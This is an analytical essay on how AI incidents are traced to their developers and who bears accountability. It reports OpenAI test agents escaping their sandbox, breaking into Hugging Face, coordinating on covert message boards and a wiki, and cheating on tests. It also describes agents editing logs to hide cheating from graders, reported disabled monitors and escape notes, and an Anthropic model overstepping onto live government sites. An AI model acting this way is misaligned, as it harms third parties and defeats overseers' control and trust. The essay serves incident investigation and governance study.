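# Attribution and accountability after a catastrophic AI incident

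## What it means to trace a disaster to an AI developer

Attribution means establishing which AI system caused harm and which people or organisations built and ran it. Accountability may follow, meaning that someone has to explain their conduct and bear legal, financial or political consequences for it. Investigators have long done both for aircraft, medicines and chemical plants. Both are harder with AI agents (AI models connected to tools so that they can take a series of actions on their own). The chain from the model to the damage usually involves several companies, and the people who trained the model often cannot predict what it will do.

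The OECD definition of an AI incident, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) quote in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, covers any event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property or the environment, so one injured person is enough. California law sets a much higher threshold for a catastrophe. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which also requires developers to report certain incidents, treats a risk as catastrophic if an advanced model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The AI incidents that investigators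 and courts have worked through so far fall well below that threshold, so they are good evidence of how tracing works but only indirect evidence of how it would work after a disaster.

### The questions inside "who did it?"

Take an invented case. On a January night an agent disables a regional power grid. Breakers open at forty substations within three minutes, and the commands came through the remote-access account of a maintenance contractor. "Who did it?" now covers at least six questions:

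1. Was an AI system the actor at all?
2. Which model was it, and which running copy of that model?
3. Who deployed it?
4. Who developed it?
5. Why did it act as it did?
6. Who is at fault?

The grid company can use its own records to partly determine whether an AI was acting. Forty substations in three minutes is too fast for a person at a keyboard, though an ordinary script could manage it. A series of commands that changes sensibly whenever one fails would suggest an agent, but would not identify the model.

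Identifying the model may not show who was using it, because a popular model can be running in thousands of sessions at once for different customers. Investigators need to find the particular session, which requires logs from the company whose computers ran the model. Those logs can lead to an account even if the name on it is false. Identifying the person or firm behind the account takes other evidence, such as billing records, contracts and testimony. The account holder may also be a victim, if a thief used its credentials.

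The developer is often easy to identify. If a contractor openly rents a well-known model, it can name the developer on the first morning, before anyone has found the session. If another firm has modified the model, investigators will also want licences and version records.

Investigators must still explain why the agent opened the breakers and caused the blackout. Someone may have planted an instruction in a maintenance ticket, which the agent then followed. The agent may have misread an order to isolate one faulty line, or its training may have rewarded a habit that was disastrous here. To choose between these explanations, investigators need the model's input and output text, and ideally the chance to run the same version again under the same conditions. Fault depends on separate evidence about what people knew, what their tests had found, and which precautions were normal in the industry.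 A court could find the contractor at fault for giving an agent control of breakers without requiring human approval, even while engineers still disagreed about why the agent opened them.

### Who holds which records

Suppose a large laboratory trained the model, a small software firm trained it further for utility work (fine-tuning), and a cloud company hosted the result. The contractor built an agent with it, and one of the contractor's employees gave the agent its task that night.

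| Party | Part in the blackout | Records it would normally hold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Laboratory that trained the original model | Training data and methods, test results, a log of changes between versions |
| Fine-tuner | Software firm that adapted the model | Its own training data and settings, and the version it started from |
| Hosting provider | Cloud company that ran the model | Inputs and outputs, times, session identifiers, the customer's account |
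| Deployer | Contractor that built the agent and connected it to the grid | Standing instructions, surrounding code, tool permissions, tool logs |
| User | Employee who set the task | The request itself, account settings, permissions granted |
| Victim | Grid company and its customers | Commands received, source account, network traffic, damage |

One company can fill several of these roles. Large AI laboratories, for example, commonly both train and host their models. The records also vary in completeness. Ezell and colleagues compiled a much fuller inventory, partly to advise developers and deployers on what to keep.

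Nobody sees both the agent's harmful actions and the model calls behind them, a problem that *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls an observability gap. The victim sees the actions and where they appeared to come from. The provider sees calls to its model and the accounts that made them, but not what the agent did with the answers, because the agent's program and tools run on the deployer's machines. In the grid case, the cloud company holds a session full of text about substations, somewhere among all its other sessions, while the grid company holds a list of breaker commands, and neither can match the two alone. The same gap appeared on a smaller scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attribution came only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

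Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers create the same difficulty and that existing methods (platform records, infrastructure logs, financial trails, legal process) suffice for individual incidents. They worry about agents generating incidents faster than investigators can work through them. That concern has less force for a disaster such as a blackout with dozens of deaths, because investigators would prioritize it.

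A bigger worry is that providers may delete their records before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage rules, or longer where the law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers terms under which they stored nothing by default. A grid company that takes six weeks to work out which provider to ask may find that the records are gone. If the deployer runs the model on its own computers, there is no outside provider to ask.

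Even when an incident is fully attributed, why it happened can remain unclear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. The model, version and developer were all known, but OpenAI could only hypothesise that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have together caused the problem. Ezell and colleagues give a second case, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that made it possible to extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Outsiders still cannot tell from the public advisories whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway.

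More records would help somewhat in such cases. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and that text can contain a false assumption or an openly stated bad plan. But the written reasoning does not always match what produced the action, so an investigator has to treat it as a lead to check.

### When nobody saw it coming

Suppose that investigators have settled everything except fault, and every engineer involved truthfully testifies that the blackout surprised them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, an ability to know and consider the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The engineers' surprise casts doubt on whether they met the second condition. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility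 gap*, argued that with learning machines, this lack of foresight can remove responsibility altogether.

Matthias begins with the ordinary rule for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which lists what the machine will do and so lets the operator make an informed decision about using it. But a manual can't list behaviour that a machine will learn later. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn from the building's traffic, and nobody in the building controlled it. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control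 over the machine to be blamed fairly. In his view, society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

Matthias's argument only partly fits present-day agents. It relies on machines that keep learning while in use, but a hosted language model's parameters usually stay fixed between releases, so its developer can at least test the model that customers will run. Matthias's other reason applies better. Engineers can only infer what a neural network has learned by testing it, and an agent in use will encounter emails, web pages and tools that no test included.

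The blackout also raises nearly the opposite difficulty, because too many people each had a little control. Thompson (1980), writing about government, observed that when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. This is the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates the four levels at which she found it. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions; separate teams write separate parts, often on top of outsiders' code; programs depend on other programs; and it can be hard to tell a hardware fault from a software fault.

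The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. The analysts who reconstructed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person. Cooper and colleagues point out that machine learning adds to this difficulty, because a firm that builds on a ready-made model is using a component that many other people made. They still regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address.

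The main reply to both worries is to look at earlier decisions. Although nobody chose the blackout, someone chose to train a system whose behaviour they could not predict, someone chose to release it, and someone chose to connect it to the breakers. These are ordinary human acts for which people can answer. Matthias partly grants this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of that type if it had not properly advertised the dangers. He treats this as a separate matter, and adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell.

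I would locate the real disagreement in how much foresight blame requires.

Matthias considers the possibility that a maker knows the statistics, say that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, but dismisses it because a statistic is no guarantee against error. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, requires much less. An executive who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable is responsible for them, even without foreseeing the specific act of a particular subordinate. Thompson was writing about oil companies and security agencies, but the standard applies easily to AI developers. A developer whose agents have repeatedly exceeded their instructions in testing cannot excuse itself by saying that it never foresaw what would happen to these forty substations. Thompson's standard seems more convincing, since nobody excuses a drunk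 driver for being unable to name his victim in advance.

Thompson also rejects an excuse that a laboratory in a competitive industry might make, that someone else would have released the system if it had not. If we accept this excuse from one company, every other company can use it too, and then no one is responsible.

Thompson admits that his account has a limit, which matters more as disasters grow. After everyone who deserves blame has received a share, the harm can still exceed the sum of what the individuals did. A manager who waived one test did something wrong, but the wrong is hardly in proportion to fifty deaths. Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance and making them responsible for finding and correcting defects in how the organisation works, so that a later failure to do so is plainly theirs.

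Courts need not wait for an agreed theory of blame, because the law has several routes to compensation, each requiring different proof. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The blackout's victims would have to show that the developer or the contractor owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage that was not too remote. Strict liability applies however much care the defendant took, and many legal systems impose a form of it for defective products. The engineers' surprise would then be no defence, although the victims would still have to prove whose product opened the breakers. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for another's wrongful act. The contractor could be vicariously liable for a careless employee who set up the agent. It is harder to say whether it could be vicariously liable for the agent's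 own acts, since an AI agent is not a legal person and the doctrine was developed for wrongs committed by people.

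## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, and took credentials, private code and some data. For about a week, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. The damage was tiny by the standard of California's law on catastrophic risk. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test they were taking, according to a timeline Hugging Face later published (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

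The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents escaped their test environment through flaws in an internal OpenAI server. They then broke into Hugging Face using leaked credentials and flaws in its data processing, apparently to look for the test's answers.

### From break-in to admission

The dates on OpenAI's side come mainly from the technical report it published on 26 August. The main source for the victim's side is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July.

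| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Investigates an alert about its agents and lets the test continue |
| 5 July | | Finds that agents have taken over an internal server, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | | Resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in | Does not notice |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, naming no culprit | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
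| 19 July | | Receives an alert about an attack on its own systems |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI what its own inquiry has found | Finds Hugging Face credentials and makes the link |
| 21 July | | Publicly admits that its models were responsible |

OpenAI, the company responsible for the breach, sent Hugging Face a routine enquiry on 17 July. OpenAI used Hugging Face's services, had read about the breach, and wanted to know whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data.

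Accounts differ slightly on the date of this first contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists it under 16 July. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July (carried by The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). Wolf may not have counted a customer's enquiry, or may not have known of it.

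On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to separate serious security alerts from routine ones, flagged the intrusion. By 16 July, the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had established how the attacker got in, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. A later timeline covers about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July.

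A victim's own records would not normally show this much. The agents had taken over a third party's application on a cloud service and used it as a base for the attack. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched the logged commands against its own platform records. This partly closed the observability gap between victim and provider, but only because the agents had left logs on an outside machine that Hugging Face could reach. If an agent worked directly from its deployer's servers, the victim would probably have only its own records.

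Hugging Face wanted AI models to read the log because a person would have needed days. It first tried leading commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The material was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. It says the work then took hours. It also used GLM-5.2 to decode most of the commands and data that the agents had encrypted.

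Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to switch models in the middle of an emergency. A hospital or a water company might not, and the delay would bring other firms' logs closer to deletion. Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models, but a victim needs that approval before the attack.

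Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it or who was running the model. In its disclosure, it guessed that the attacker was either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong. The main attacker was an unreleased research prototype, running inside OpenAI with its usual safeguards deliberately reduced, alongside copies of a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The guesses were sensible given what Hugging Face knew, but they would have led an investigator to look for a malicious user, and there was none. Comparing the attacker's output with samples from public models might have detected GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could not have identified the prototype, because nobody outside OpenAI had samples of it.

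### How the two inquiries met

OpenAI discovered its part in the intrusion through a separate attack, by agents on its own research systems. Shortly after noon UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account use on those systems. OpenAI states that this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, which had ended six days earlier. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests that evening.

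They also analysed a file that agents had stored on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The file led them to one customer's account there, where the agents had been keeping stolen data and attack tools. OpenAI arranged to preserve the account's files before removing them from public view. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and asked Hugging Face to replace them.

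Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of the OpenAI server that the agents had misused.

These matches vary in strength. A replaced credential is weak evidence on its own, because Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets as a precaution. OpenAI says that Hugging Face had detected these particular credentials as stolen, which makes them better evidence, but OpenAI concluded from them only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The shared account is stronger evidence because each company found it separately, but its login details had leaked publicly, so a stranger could in principle have used it too. Only the hostname pointed to OpenAI specifically. Together, the three matches left no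 serious possibility of coincidence.

The hostname might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI days earlier. Hugging Face had it by 20 July at the latest, but its 16 July disclosure mentions no such lead. OpenAI's report records the match but gives neither the date Hugging Face first had the hostname nor the reason it had not led to OpenAI. It is therefore unclear whether Hugging Face missed the clue or had only just found it.

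There are several possible explanations. The name was one detail among thousands of logged actions, and may have meant nothing to the analysts until OpenAI called. The name of an internal server also need not include the name of the company that owns it. Or the analysts may have recognised the name and reasonably taken OpenAI for another victim, since the attack was coming from a machine that belonged to someone else. This last possibility would matter most in a larger disaster, because an agent that works through other people's computers leaves the names of many innocent parties in the logs, and investigators can easily mistake the developer for one of them.

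By making the link, the companies settled most of the questions about who was responsible, because OpenAI had developed the models, hosted them, deployed them as agents and set their task. In the previous section's hypothetical blackout, separate firms held those roles, and finding one would not have identified the others.

The public account of which models were involved changed over the following weeks. In its admission of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". CyberScoop's *OpenAI says model test was behind Hugging Face hack* wrongly reported that the attacker had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product. On 28 July OpenAI said the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. In August it added that the prototype had done most of the damage. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part, which included repeating one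 of the break-in techniques and copying some private data.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using an internal server, meant only for supplying software packages, to exchange notes with other agents. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

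On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan for open connections on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have considered the activity normal for a test of hacking ability.

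The package server failed under the agents' traffic late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes, which together showed that agents had gained administrator control of the server. This time OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and notified the server software's maker. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Within days of the repair, the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access by a different method.

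OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board and of what communication between the agents implied. Yet one of the company's teams had seen the board in May, and its responders had identified it again in June. The leaders therefore treated the incident as a compromised server to repair, not as evidence that the agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions. This is a small instance of the problem of many hands, since people in the company had the relevant knowledge but those making the decision did not.

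Reuters' sources also say that agents had left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's controls, and one source says that monitoring systems had been found disconnected in earlier tests. These claims deserve some caution because Reuters could not establish whether either was linked to the July attack, and OpenAI said that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

It seems that acting on the warnings of 5 July could have prevented the intrusion. The break-in began in cybersecurity tests that OpenAI restarted on 7 July, so keeping them suspended until someone understood the agents' behaviour would have prevented this particular attack. Repairing the server was not enough, because the agents found another flaw in it. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, attributes a stronger claim to OpenAI than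 its report makes. The report says only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The warnings are also relevant to fault. OpenAI could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face specifically, but by 5 July it knew that its agents had taken over a server without permission, and one of its teams had already seen them reach the internet. Under Thompson's "should have known" standard, that is considerable notice. In OpenAI's defence, the people who had to decide on 5 July had evidence only of damage to OpenAI's own systems, and they responded to it.

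OpenAI is now defining which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test. It also now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after learning what to look for.

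### If OpenAI had found nothing, stayed silent or deleted its logs

OpenAI nearly missed the intrusion. It reports no alert during the intrusion itself, and the alert that led to the discovery came from a later attack on its own systems. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, Hugging Face would still have had the retrieved logs, the Organization 1 account and, eventually, the hostname. It would also have known that the attacker wanted data connected with a particular hacking test, which would have narrowed the suspects to people running that test. Law enforcement could have demanded connection records from the storage platform and the cloud company. Such an inquiry would probably have led to OpenAI, though in weeks or months rather than a day.

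Later events partly support this. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had apparently been probing Hugging Face as early as May, and two outside experts told Reuters that they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. So outsiders can sometimes identify a developer's agents. But the experts were comparing the new traces with activity already linked to OpenAI's agents, and that link existed because OpenAI had admitted the July attack. Investigators of a first incident would have no such activity for comparison. Where an agent runs on a hosted model, planted signals that investigators can look for in the provider's logs might help.

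OpenAI could most easily have hidden its role on 20 July, before it called to ask for the credentials to be replaced. It could have cleaned up its own systems without calling. After the call it was too late, because Hugging Face could match the same evidence from its side. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market flotation, which gave it commercial reasons to keep quiet, but it told the public within a day of linking itself to the intrusion.

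Going public also led to lawsuits and calls for prosecution. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris deliberately released a program built to enter other people's computers, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose to send agents into Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Lawmakers face a tradeoff, because imposing the full penalty after a prompt admission gives the next company less reason to make one, while imposing no penalty gives companies less reason to prevent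 the harm.

Although OpenAI cooperated, outsiders had to wait for it to release the facts. Three days after the admission, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 27 July Hugging Face was asking for the agents' full execution traces, the complete record of what they did, and that OpenAI had not agreed. The full technical report came out five weeks after the admission, on the same day as a separate review by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

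A delay in attribution would be far more dangerous after a disaster with many deaths. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. In the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission, the public evidence would not have ruled out a Chinese model. If the agents had shut down hospitals, governments might have felt compelled to respond within those five days, based on a guess about who was responsible.

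If OpenAI had deleted its logs, there would still have been evidence of who did it, because Hugging Face had its own copy of thousands of the agents' actions and other companies held further traces. But there would have been no reliable account of why the agents did it. For instance, OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. This is good evidence that apparently impossible tasks pushed the agents towards cheating, and it comes entirely from OpenAI's records. So does the finding that probing of off-limits systems became more common during the prototype's training. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue, which matters a great deal for fault, would probably have stayed unknown as well.

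Records can also be lost unintentionally. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in early July, it wiped the agents' message board as a side effect, though it had preserved the old server's storage. OpenAI also found that the agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their own logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. It says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

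US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence to keep it out of a lawsuit, and in some cases can let a jury assume that the missing records were unfavourable to that party. But a victim can ask for this only after working out whom to sue.

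## Incidents found by outsiders or disclosed months later

OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in eight days after it ended. Other incidents in 2026 took months to surface. Outside researchers found one on a public website, and laboratories found others by reviewing their own logs. None did much damage, so no victim was pressing for an answer, which may be partly why they took so long to surface.

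### The German wiki

After the Hugging Face attack, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers tried several ways of finding AI agents on the open internet. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of site an agent with restricted web access might still be able to write to, and its answers included early wikis (Willison, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). In August the search led them to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

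Agents had begun posting links there on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, sharing answers to timed tasks and tips for cheating. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reported that they then added roughly 400 pages a day, while the moderator could remove only about 100. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a flurry on 1 and 2 July.

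The moderator spent tens of hours on the clean-up and unknowingly destroyed evidence. The researchers could rebuild the deleted pages only because the wiki had kept its edit history. On a small website without such a history, they would have had nothing left to examine by August.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The names alone are weak evidence. Anyone could edit the wiki, so a prankster could have chosen them, and another company's model might call itself OpenAI's if its training text mentioned OpenAI often enough. The tasks are slightly better evidence. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes them as timed web searches in several rounds. They resemble the tests that laboratories set their models, which suggests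 an AI laboratory but doesn't identify which one.

Network addresses are harder to fake. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reported that IP addresses linked the agents to OpenAI, and that addresses associated with OpenAI visited the wiki in June, after which posting fell sharply. The first claim is stronger, because an agent that posts from an OpenAI address is probably running on OpenAI's systems, while a visit from such an address shows only that somebody there looked at a public website. Nolan describes the visitors more loosely, as people or entities tied to known OpenAI web addresses. The researchers inferred that employees had found the activity and shut the agents down, but the timing is also consistent with a test that ended that week. Because the server logs contained IP addresses, the researchers published a redacted version of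 their findings, which makes this evidence harder for others to check.

Two unnamed people also confirmed the agents' origin to Reuters. Together these clues were strong evidence, though OpenAI could have disputed each one.

When the report came out on 4 September, a spokesperson would not say whether the agents were OpenAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that they were, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduced the company's statement, which referred to "our agents". The acknowledgement is better evidence than everything before it, because a company has little reason to claim such an incident falsely.

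It is less clear when OpenAI found out. If the June visitors were employees, someone at the company knew within about a month of the first post. Reuters' sources say officials learned of it only weeks before September. Both could be true, because an engineer who stops a misbehaving test may not tell the executives. OpenAI had also given regulators and legislators some information privately. The European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. A letter from Rep. Casar's office quotes a footnote in which OpenAI told Congress about "earlier training and evaluation activities" in May. On 2 September, two days before the wiki report, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had still not released the logs that members of Congress had requested.

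Once people knew what to look for, volunteers found one site after another, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes. Reuters reported traces on at least ten, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. OpenAI said its own wider review had found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. That may well be right, since the activity on these sites was closer to spam than to hacking. But it does not explain how the company failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages on public websites over several weeks, a question Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) put to it.

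The volunteers' success is encouraging for anyone who has to trace an agent without its developer's help. However, they could find only agents that wrote readable text in public on the kinds of site that somebody thought to check. The search was also easier because so many of these agents included OpenAI's name in their own names. The researchers had only the agents' posts to work from, and they said that the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI holds, would probably reveal much more about motives, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*.

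### A government portal, visa forms and a police tip

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's welfare payments and public health insurance. This was during the busiest week on the wiki, but the timing alone does not show that the same agents were involved. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

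For the first part of the delay, from June until August, OpenAI did not know what had happened. It then knew for between ten days and six weeks before the government did. A company needs some of that time to check its facts, but it can warn a victim to save records while it is still checking.

For investigators, the main harm from such a delay is the loss of independent evidence. An agency that deletes its web logs after 60 days would have had none from 18 June by the time OpenAI called. If it kept them for 90 days, it would have had six days left to save them. OpenAI's records could still show that its agents were responsible, but a government whose logs had expired would have to rely on the developer's account of what the agents did and how far they got. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, each company could check its evidence against the other's. If the agents had altered benefit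 records, officials would also have paid benefits based on the false entries for twelve weeks.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it, in May and again in August. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

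Anthropic found the forms when it reviewed old logs, and it reported them to the government. Without that review, the department might never have learned where the forms came from. An incomplete application can look like one an ordinary applicant abandoned, and the model had not broken into anything, so there was no intrusion to investigate.

Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. The police understandably criticised the delay, since detectives may act on a tip long before they learn it is false.

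### How much a log review can find

A laboratory's review of old logs can find only what the laboratory recorded and thought to search for. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had reached real systems during security exercises. A later review found a fourth that the first scan of the transcripts had missed. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a November study of that year's incidents, collects several such undercounts. In one case, models in training at OpenAI wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes. OpenAI was monitoring 20 per cent of the samples, and the monitor detected the behaviour six weeks later.

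OpenAI has said that reviewing its petabytes of agent logs (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) will take months, and that it has been notifying dozens of third parties.

Outsiders can sometimes find incidents that these reviews have not yet reported. Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses. It found that on three occasions between 25 May and 21 June, agents probed data providers for security flaws when ordinary requests failed. One target was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a different body from Services Australia. None of the attempts succeeded. Transluce linked two of the three to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. It also found similar activity as early as March, and possibly in November 2025, well before any incident that developers had disclosed.

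After a disaster such as a blackout, a laboratory would know the date, the hour and the names of the substations, so it could check its logs quickly if it chose to. Reviewers looking for unknown incidents, by contrast, have to read everything. The laboratory would need longer to find the earlier, smaller incidents that should have served as a warning. Those matter most for deciding fault, and similar incidents took months to emerge in 2026.

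### Knowing who acted and knowing why

Lemieux and Abouzeid give each incident two separate confidence ratings. The first, "actor attribution", is their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions. This corresponds to the first question in the blackout example, so the rating can be high even when nobody knows whose agent it was. The second is their confidence in the stated reason for the agent's behaviour.

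Their table has 16 rows, some of which group several incidents. Thirteen rows have a high rating for attribution, and only one has a high rating for cause. That one is a set of economic experiments on price-fixing, where researchers could vary the conditions and compare the results. Sorted by who supplied the evidence, the ratings are as follows:

| Source of the evidence | Rows | Attribution | Cause |
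|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only, apart from press coverage or an unfinished outside review | 11 | 10 high, 1 medium | 4 medium, 7 low |
| Developer, victim and outside reviewers (Hugging Face) | 1 | High | Medium |
| Government testers | 1 | High | Medium |
| Independent investigators (Transluce) | 1 | High to medium | Medium |
| Academic experiments | 1 | High | High |
| Victim only | 1 | Low | Low |

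The Anthropic security incidents illustrate the gap between the two ratings. In July Anthropic attributed them mainly to faults in the test set-up, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had leaned towards that belief. The explanation changed, but there was never any doubt about which models had acted. The Hugging Face attack is similar, since Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside reviewers still give different accounts of what the agents were trying to achieve.

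The scoring rules also widen the gap. A causal explanation gets a high rating only if a controlled comparison or independent corroboration supports it. Lemieux and Abouzeid set no such condition for attribution, so a developer's word can be enough for a high rating on attribution but not on causal explanation. This makes some sense, because a developer gains little by falsely saying that its model caused an incident, but it may well prefer to blame a faulty test rather than the model's behavior.

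A more serious problem is that the table includes only incidents with a public primary source, such as a developer's disclosure, a government report or a victim's own account. A developer that discloses an incident has usually already identified its own model, which almost guarantees a high rating for attribution. If a hospital still blames an unknown criminal gang for something an agent did, the incident is not in the table. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their cases are selected in this way and warn that the table cannot show how common such incidents are.

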